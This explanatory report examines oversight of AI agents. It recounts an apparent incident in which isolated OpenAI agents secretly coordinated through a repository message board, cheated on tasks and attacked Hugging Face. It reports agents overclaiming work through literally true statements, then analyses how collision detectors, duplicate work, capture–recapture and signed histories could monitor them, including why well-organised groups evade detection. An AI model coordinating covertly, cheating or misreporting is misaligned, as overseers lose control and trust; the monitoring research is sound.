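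The technical report shows that one OpenAI team had seen an agent using the board in late May, and that the June 27 alert led responders to it again. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the board was cleared as a side effect of rebuilding the repository, and that the leaders responsible on July 5 weren't aware of the board or of how significant the agents' communication was. Anderson's statement is therefore true of those leaders but not of the company as a whole.

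The technical report's sentence about June 27 says that responders linked the port sweep to an evaluation that was using the repository as a message board. It is slightly unclear whether the responders knew about the board at the time or OpenAI added that description with hindsight. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, takes the sentence to mean that they traced the activity to the board at the time. Even if they didn't, the late-May sighting shows that somebody at OpenAI already knew about the board.

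People had seen the board, so OpenAI needed a way to get that information to whoever could stop the tests, as well as better detection. Another alarm about overloaded servers would not have helped if the on-call staff had again decided that the test could continue. OpenAI now plans to define which signals staff must escalate, including unauthorized coordination between agents. Under such a rule, the June 27 alert should have reached senior staff a week before the outage.

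The rebuild could also have destroyed evidence, just as an overwrite can. OpenAI says it preserved the old repository's storage, so its own investigators could presumably still read the notes. Wijk and colleagues received only one transcript from before the rebuild, so their detailed account of how the agents worked together comes from the second round of messages.

Anderson also argues that shutting down groups of agents favors those that are more persistent and harder to detect. The July agents partly fit this, because they put their messages in folder names, while the earlier ones had written them in files. But OpenAI had removed the shared login, so the agents may simply have used what was still available. OpenAI notes that some of the July agents had been trained while the first board existed. They could have learned to look for such channels then, in which case clearing the board would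 not have removed the habit.

### HOLD, VETO and owner

An overloaded server is a sign that agents are getting in each other's way. On the new board, they developed rules to prevent that. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to wait, or VETO to block a proposed action. An agent could also be the "owner" of a shared item, which meant others were supposed to leave it alone. Wijk and colleagues counted about 3,800 coordination messages from July 7 to 13, roughly 5% of the messages and files on the board.

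Nothing forced agents to follow these rules, but the rules sometimes worked well. One team was supposed to attack a program and had built an altered copy of it, hoping to make the task easier. Agent B owned the copy, and only B was supposed to write it to the shared storage. When the copy disappeared and B didn't respond, agent D tested a backup, checked how long a teammate had waited in a similar situation, and announced a countdown to uploading it. Nobody objected, so D uploaded the backup. B later returned, thanked D, and agreed not to write anything itself.

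A database lock with a time limit works much the same way. If several agents had uploaded different backups, they could have overwritten each other's work and caused errors that a person might have investigated. D's caution prevented this, but the team was still trying to cheat.

In other cases the rules failed. One agent announced a riskier plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none replied. Another posted a HOLD but later found its repository overwritten anyway. To keep its next job from running the wrong code, it decided to restore the old version and post a VETO. During the attack on Hugging Face, an agent wrote that others were blocking its work and had ignored its requests to pause.

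Collisions like these might alert an overseer, but the agents complained about them on the message board, and nothing in OpenAI's timeline indicates that anyone at the company was reading the board. The agents also tried to fix the causes. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action, at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures so that others could check who had sent a message. They had signed 429 messages by the end of July 13.

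Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. They warn that those agents may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated. The individual cases show what the rules could do, but we don't know how often agents obeyed a HOLD.

### A signal that depends on poor coordination

In the experiments on coordination described earlier, agents that coordinated well had fewer visible conflicts. Suppose 100 agents work together on something forbidden, and each has a 2% chance per day of causing a collision that a person notices. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one such collision in a day is

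1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

If rules like HOLD reduce each agent's chance to 0.1%, the probability falls to about 10%. With 1,200 agents at 0.1%, it is about 70%, so a larger group partly offsets the effect of the rules. Even a well-organized group may therefore be detected if it is large enough, but only if someone outside the group sees the collisions.

Agents can also make an outage less likely without trying to hide anything. On July 9, one agent noted that the board's main list of entries had grown to 14 megabytes. Agents began creating mailboxes, separate folders where others could leave them messages, and about 19,500 messages involved a mailbox.

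If 100 agents each read a 14-megabyte list once a minute, the server has to send 1,400 megabytes a minute. One agent's mailbox eventually held 124 entries, or about 25 kilobytes if each entry is 200 characters. If the 100 agents read mailboxes of that size instead, the server would send only 2.5 megabytes a minute. OpenAI doesn't say which requests caused the July 4 outage, but a group that sorts its messages into mailboxes is less likely to overload a server, even if it uses the messages to plan an attack.

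The agents in the earlier experiments were assigned to work together or on the same system, but OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated, so they had no legitimate reason to tell each other to wait. A single HOLD message would have been stronger evidence of unauthorized cooperation than the outage was. Thousands of such messages accumulated on OpenAI's own server before responders began shutting down the board on July 20.

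## Can collisions be turned into a deliberate monitor?

The collisions described so far happened by accident, and people often learned of them late or not at all. An overseer could use software that detects more of them, or give several agents the same work so that one agent's error is likely to contradict the other agents' results.

*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems in which agents work through code, lists consistent shared state and human oversight as separate open problems. STORM, S-Bus and CoAgent, three systems from May and June 2026, address shared state. They detect collisions that git would miss, but report them to the agents rather than to a person.

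### STORM: refusing writes based on old files

STORM, the system in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, puts all the agents in one folder and numbers the versions of every file. Suppose agent A is editing `client.py` and has also read `limits.py`, which contains the connection limit.

1. A reads both files. STORM records that A received version 7 of `client.py` and version 4 of `limits.py`.
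2. Agent B changes `limits.py`, which becomes version 5.
3. A tries to save `client.py`, and STORM compares every version on A's record with the current one.
4. Nobody else has touched `client.py`, but `limits.py` has changed, so STORM refuses the save.
5. A rereads `limits.py` and tries again. For a short time, STORM reserves `client.py` for A, so that two agents can't keep invalidating each other's work.

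This is optimistic concurrency control applied to each save. It would have caught the stale read in the flight-booking example if the agent had read the trip date through STORM.

The designers tested STORM on 16 Python projects with missing code. The table shows the average share of each project's tests that the finished code passed.

| Model | One agent | Four agents in separate worktrees | Four agents with STORM |
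|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% | 44.0% | 63.2% |

STORM did better than worktrees with every model, but better than a single agent only with Sonnet. When every test counted equally, so that large projects dominated the score, STORM came first with all three models.

A manager agent reviewed the other agents' work. With Sonnet, it accepted 91.8% of attempts when the agents used worktrees (about 0.3 rejections per run), 81.2% with STORM and up to four agents (about 1.1), and 67.1% with STORM and up to eight (about 3.4). STORM with up to eight agents also had the highest average pass rate, 87.1%, so an overseer who took rejections as a sign of bad work would have preferred the worktrees, even though their code passed fewer tests.

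Some refusals are false alarms, because STORM treats a file as a single unit and refuses a save even if the two agents edited unrelated functions. STORM can also miss a collision as it happens, because an agent can write to a file with an ordinary shell command, which STORM can detect only afterward. By then it can't prevent an overwrite, but it can still report it to a person.

To learn much from a refusal, a person would need a log of which agent tried to save, what it had read, and who had changed that content since. The log should also keep the refused text. In the earlier example where B sets the limit to 1,200 by mistake, A's refused value of 130 next to its accepted value of 1,230 would show that something odd had happened between the two attempts.

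STORM's agents also have to write a one-line comment above each block of code they change, giving their name and what they intended. This seems to help the agents, since Sonnet's average pass rate fell to 70.9% without the comments. The comments would also help an investigator if the agents described their intentions accurately.

### S-Bus: recording what each agent has read

S-Bus tracks what each agent has read by recording the web requests agents use to fetch shared text, so it doesn't depend on what the agents report. When an agent saves something, the server checks whether anything that agent has read has since changed.

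In an example from *S-Bus*, four agents are fixing a bug in Django. Two of them read a shared description that lists the database as PostgreSQL. Another agent then changes the description to SQLite. When one of the first two tries to save a script written for PostgreSQL, S-Bus refuses it because the description has changed since that agent read it. The agents don't write to any of the same data, and neither had to declare what it had read.

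The paper tested this with groups of four agents designing data pipelines, each responsible for one component. With the check off, 590 of 639 saves (92%) relied on at least one item that had since changed, compared with none of the 638 accepted saves when it was on. The check rejected about 15 saves per trial, but the agents reread the items and tried again, and every trial finished.

Those refusals would have been of little use to a person. If 92% of saves collide and 5% are faulty, at most 5.4% of the colliding saves can be faulty. The collision rate was high because the test was designed so that all four agents constantly changed items the others needed.

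The paper also shows that agents' own lists of what they used can be unreliable. Agents running GPT-4o-mini listed the items they had used at each step. In a sample of 400 cases, a language model judged 32% of the claimed uses to be wrong, while a person judged 49% to be wrong. Much of the difference came from unclear cases.

Newer agents can mislead people with statements that are literally true. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reviewed a program and reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". It had, but it never opened 85 of them, and it missed two of the four defects researchers had planted. A record of which files the agent opened would have shown that it skipped those 85.

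S-Bus's record is limited because it shows what an agent received, not what it used. In a separate test with GPT-4o-mini, only 26.1% of the agents' references to shared items came with a fetch in the same step. Agents often relied on text they had fetched earlier, so S-Bus keeps its record for the whole session to include those earlier fetches.

An agent can also clear the alarm by rereading an item without reconsidering its work. In the paper, an add-on fetched the latest version of any item an agent mentioned but didn't make the agent rewrite its text. The results were as corrupted as with no check. A useful log would therefore show whether the agent's text changed between the refused save and the accepted one. If it didn't, the agent may have judged the intervening change irrelevant or ignored it.

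Passing the check also doesn't mean that the result makes sense. When four agents wrote to a single item, S-Bus's retries let in more of their contributions, including incompatible ones such as different targets for the same investment portfolio. All 90 final texts contained contradictions, compared with 77 of 90 without the check. S-Bus also depends on agents not falsifying version numbers or lists of what they have read, so it can't be relied on to catch an agent that is hiding something.

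### CoAgent: letting the agent decide what matters

STORM and S-Bus refuse a save even if the conflicting change has nothing to do with the agent's task. CoAgent, built by Lyu and colleagues, lets the agent judge whether the change matters. It puts the agents in a fixed order before they start, and is designed to produce the same result as if they had worked one at a time in that order. If an agent changes something that a later one has already read, CoAgent notifies the later agent, which decides whether its own work needs fixing. If two writes arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes them and reapplies them in the right one.

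In the canary case, agent A came before agent B. About 16 seconds into the run, A repaired the service, but B had already copied its faulty image. CoAgent notified B, which reread the image, concluded that only one setting of the canary was affected, and corrected it within 6.4 seconds. The run took 32.8 seconds, compared with 50.2 when the agents took turns and 63.7 when B had to start over.

Lyu and colleagues built ten pairs of conflicting tasks and ran each pair ten times with every method.

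| Method | Speed compared with taking turns | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times as fast | Only 13% of runs ended correctly |
| Locks | 1.04 times | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| Restarting after a conflict | 0.93 times | 0.95 restarts per run; 1.83 times the tokens (units of text processed) |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | The agent misjudged a notification in 5% of runs |

The agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model, so stronger models may do better. Every pair of tasks contained a real conflict, so the 5% figure doesn't show how well agents would tell relevant changes from irrelevant ones.

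An overseer could review only the changes that agents judged relevant to their own work. This would remove many false alarms, but it wouldn't show whether the changes were correct. An agent could correctly decide that a mistaken change affected its work, and then build on the mistake.

To serve as a monitor, CoAgent would need to log every notification, the agent's decision and reason, and any edit that followed. Someone should also check a sample of the dismissed notifications, since a wrong dismissal leaves no other trace. CoAgent already saves what it needs to undo each write, such as a copy of a database before an agent deletes it. This saved data could be valuable evidence, but CoAgent deletes it once the agent has finished and its changes are final.

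### Giving several agents the same work

Better collision detection doesn't help with errors in files that only one agent edits. An overseer can check for those by choosing tasks at random and giving each to a second agent. A mistake in a rarely edited file then has the same chance of being checked as one in a frequently edited file.

Anthropic tested whether agents can use this kind of overlap to detect lies. In each episode, a listener made 10 to 15 decisions about things it couldn't observe, such as which of two routes to take. It got its information from four scripted "scouts", whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the listener that any scout might be unreliable.

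Suppose one scout reports that traffic on a road is moving at 60 kilometers per hour and another reports 20. The listener knows only that one of them is wrong. If a third scout also reports 60, the second is probably lying, and the listener can start to doubt its other reports, including those no other scout can confirm.

As the dishonest scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5's route choices stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models' fell to 62%. Newer models generally did better. Every model could have found the contradictions, so overlap helps only if someone notices them and acts on them. A simple program could do part of this job. For example, one of Anthropic's comparison strategies ignored a scout as soon as two others had contradicted it.

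That strategy depends on the other scouts being right, as they always were in this experiment. If two real agents shared a mistake, the program would ignore a third agent that was right.

### Estimating how many errors everyone missed

Overlap can also show roughly how many errors remain, through a method from ecology called capture–recapture. Suppose a biologist catches 50 fish in a lake, marks them and lets them go. A later catch of 60 includes 15 marked fish, or a quarter. If that is typical of the lake, the 50 marked fish are a quarter of the total, which must be about 200. In general, if two searches find n₁ and n₂ items and have m in common, the estimated total is

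N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Engineers have used the method since 1992 to estimate how many defects remain after a software inspection, as Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) note in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*.

Anthropic didn't make this estimate, but one of its experiments provides suitable numbers. Its researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to search open-source software for security vulnerabilities in two ways. Independent agents, each assigned a section of core code, found 21. A group of 45 agents that could talk to each other and search anywhere in 15 projects found 266, including 133 in the core code. The two searches had only 12 vulnerabilities in common.

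The group therefore found 12 of the independent agents' 21 vulnerabilities, or 57%. If it found the same share of all the vulnerabilities in the core code, the total is

21 × 133 / 12 ≈ 233

Together, the searches found 142 errors (21 + 133 − 12), so about 91 would remain. This is also an estimate of the group's sensitivity, which an overseer normally can't calculate without knowing every error.

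The estimate is rough even if the method's assumptions hold. Chapman's formula, which corrects the method for small numbers, gives 226, with a 95% confidence interval of about 154 to 298. The figure of 133 is also approximate. The first formula would give about 186 if 40% of the group's findings were in core code, and about 279 if 60% were.

The method makes four assumptions:

- Both searches cover the same set of vulnerabilities.
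- Whether one search finds a vulnerability doesn't affect the other's chance of finding it.
- At least one of the searches is equally likely to find any vulnerability.
- Every finding is real, and researchers can tell when two findings are the same.

Some vulnerabilities are harder to find than others. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a benchmark from the security company Snyk, compared AI models with the company's own scanner. In one configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 found all of the SQL injection flaws (which let an attacker alter database commands) that the scanner reported, but none of the insecure network connections.

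Suppose the core code has 100 easy vulnerabilities and 300 hard ones. The independent agents find 18% of the easy ones and 1% of the hard ones, which makes 21. The group finds 61% and 24%, which makes 133. Even if the searches don't influence each other, we would expect about 12 findings in common:

100 × 0.18 × 0.61 + 300 × 0.01 × 0.24 ≈ 12

These are the same numbers as Anthropic's, but the true total is 400 instead of 233. The overlap consists mostly of easy vulnerabilities, so it makes the searches look more thorough than they were.

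An odds ratio can measure this kind of dependence. A ratio of 2 means the odds of one search finding a vulnerability are twice as high if the other search found it as if it didn't. The number both searches missed is the original estimate of 91 multiplied by this ratio.

| Odds ratio | Missed by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45 | 187 |
| 1 (no dependence) | 91 | 233 |
| 2 | 182 | 324 |
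| 4 | 363 | 505 |

Both searches used the same model, which probably pushed the ratio above 1. But the independent agents had assigned sections, while the group went wherever it expected to find the most. If the group neglected some of the assigned sections, the overlap would shrink and the ratio could fall below 1. We can't tell from the counts alone which effect was stronger.

False findings push the estimate up, because another search is unlikely to repeat them. Takamatsu and colleagues tested this on a large mathematical proof, using a nearly complete list of which parts used which others. They compared this list with the results of a text search that was right 81.8% of the time. The estimated total was 1.22 times the true one, which is 1 divided by 0.818. In Anthropic's experiment, a separate agent decided which of the group's findings were valid, so any false ones it accepted would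 have made the estimated total too high.

### Counting actions that no log recorded

An overseer could also use capture–recapture to estimate how much the logs are missing. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) replayed recorded agent sessions while repeatedly shutting down the software that collected two activity logs. A third source was the final state of the system, such as the files and records the agents left behind. A separate complete record provided the true count of actions.

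Across the 277 usable runs, the agents took 92,092 actions. At least one of the two logs had recorded 76,617 of them, the final state showed 55,517, and 46,294 appeared in both places. The formula gives

76,617 × 55,517 / 46,294 ≈ 91,881

which is only 0.2% too low. Individual runs were less exact, but the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277. If the 23 runs that Theodoro excluded, mostly for timing problems, count as failures, it did so in 269 of 300.

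When Theodoro used only the two activity logs, the interval contained the true number in just 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by an average of 54 actions out of about 330. The same interruptions affected both logs, so the logs tended to miss the same actions. The final state worked much better as a second source because the interruptions didn't affect it.

The output doesn't show when the estimate is wrong. In a simulation, Theodoro made logs lose 20% more of the actions that the final state couldn't show. The intervals were hardly any wider, but only 18.7% of them contained the true count. When 5% of the entries in all three sources were forged, none of the intervals contained it. An overseer therefore has to judge from the system's design whether the logs are likely to fail together.

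### SUNDR: making a hidden change leave a contradiction

SUNDR (Secure Untrusted Data Repository) is a file system designed to address forged and hidden records. It lets people share files through a server they don't trust. Jinyuan Li, Krohn, Mazières and Shasha described it in 2004.

In a simplified version of the design, the server keeps a history of every operation. Before a user reads or changes a file, the user's software checks the history, adds the new operation, and signs the result with a private key. The server can't forge a signature, but it could still hide one user's changes from another.

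Suppose Alice raises the connection limit to 130 and the server hides this from Bob. Bob then changes another file and signs a history that doesn't include Alice's change. If the server later shows Bob's signed history to Alice, her software will find that her change is missing and raise an alarm. To avoid the alarm, the server has to hide Alice's and Bob's new changes from each other from then on. This guarantee is called fork consistency, because the history splits into branches that the server can't rejoin without someone noticing.

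Alice and Bob can detect the split by comparing their latest histories through another channel, such as a phone call. They could also have a trusted computer update a shared file every few seconds. The server can show those updates to only one branch, so users on the other branch will see the updates stop.

SUNDR is designed to make incompatible histories recognizable, as version vectors do for replicas that lose contact. An overseer could have each agent's software sign a history of what the agent has read and written, and compare these histories regularly. If someone deleted an entry to hide an agent's change, later histories would contradict earlier ones.

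Each agent would need its own key, stored where the agent couldn't give it to others, whereas the OpenAI agents shared a login. Signed histories also don't help with unrecorded actions or show whether a recorded action was a good idea.

### What deliberate overlap costs

The clearest drawback is the extra work. Suppose agents complete 1,000 tasks and 50 have a fault, and the overseer gives 200 random tasks to a second agent that makes faults at the same rate. About 10 of the original 200 results are faulty. If the second agent repeats 60% of those faults, the other 4 will show up as disagreements. The second agent will also make about 4 faults that the first one didn't.

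Some sound results will differ too, because there are often several good ways to do a task. If this happens in 10% of the remaining 186 pairs in which both results are sound, the overseer will have about 27 disagreements to check:

| Disagreement | Number |
|---|---|
| Only the original is faulty | 4 |
| Only the duplicate is faulty | 4 |
| Both are sound but different | 19 |

About 15% of the disagreements reveal a fault in the original work, compared with 7% of the accidental collisions in the earlier example. The monitor adds 20% more work, however, and finds only 4 of the 50 faults. Giving every task to a second agent would double the work and find about 20. It would miss the other 30 because both agents make the same mistakes.

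An overseer can save money by duplicating only the tasks where a mistake would do the most harm. Comparing the behavior of two programs instead of their text would avoid flagging many harmless differences.

Coordinating agents in one workspace also costs more than running a single agent. In the tests with Sonnet, the runs with four STORM agents cost about $292, compared with $66 for one agent. Some of that money paid for better code, but an overseer who only wanted to check the single agent's work could have rerun that agent several times for the same price.

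Agents can also influence each other through a shared workspace. STORM's comments let agents see what the others intended, which helps them cooperate but could also spread a mistake, much as cheating spread in Vaid's experiments. Two agents that have read the same notes are no longer independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence and capture–recapture becomes less reliable.

Deliberate overlap doesn't require a shared workspace, though. The overseer can give two agents the same task in separate sandboxes with no common storage, then use software that neither agent can change to compare the results.
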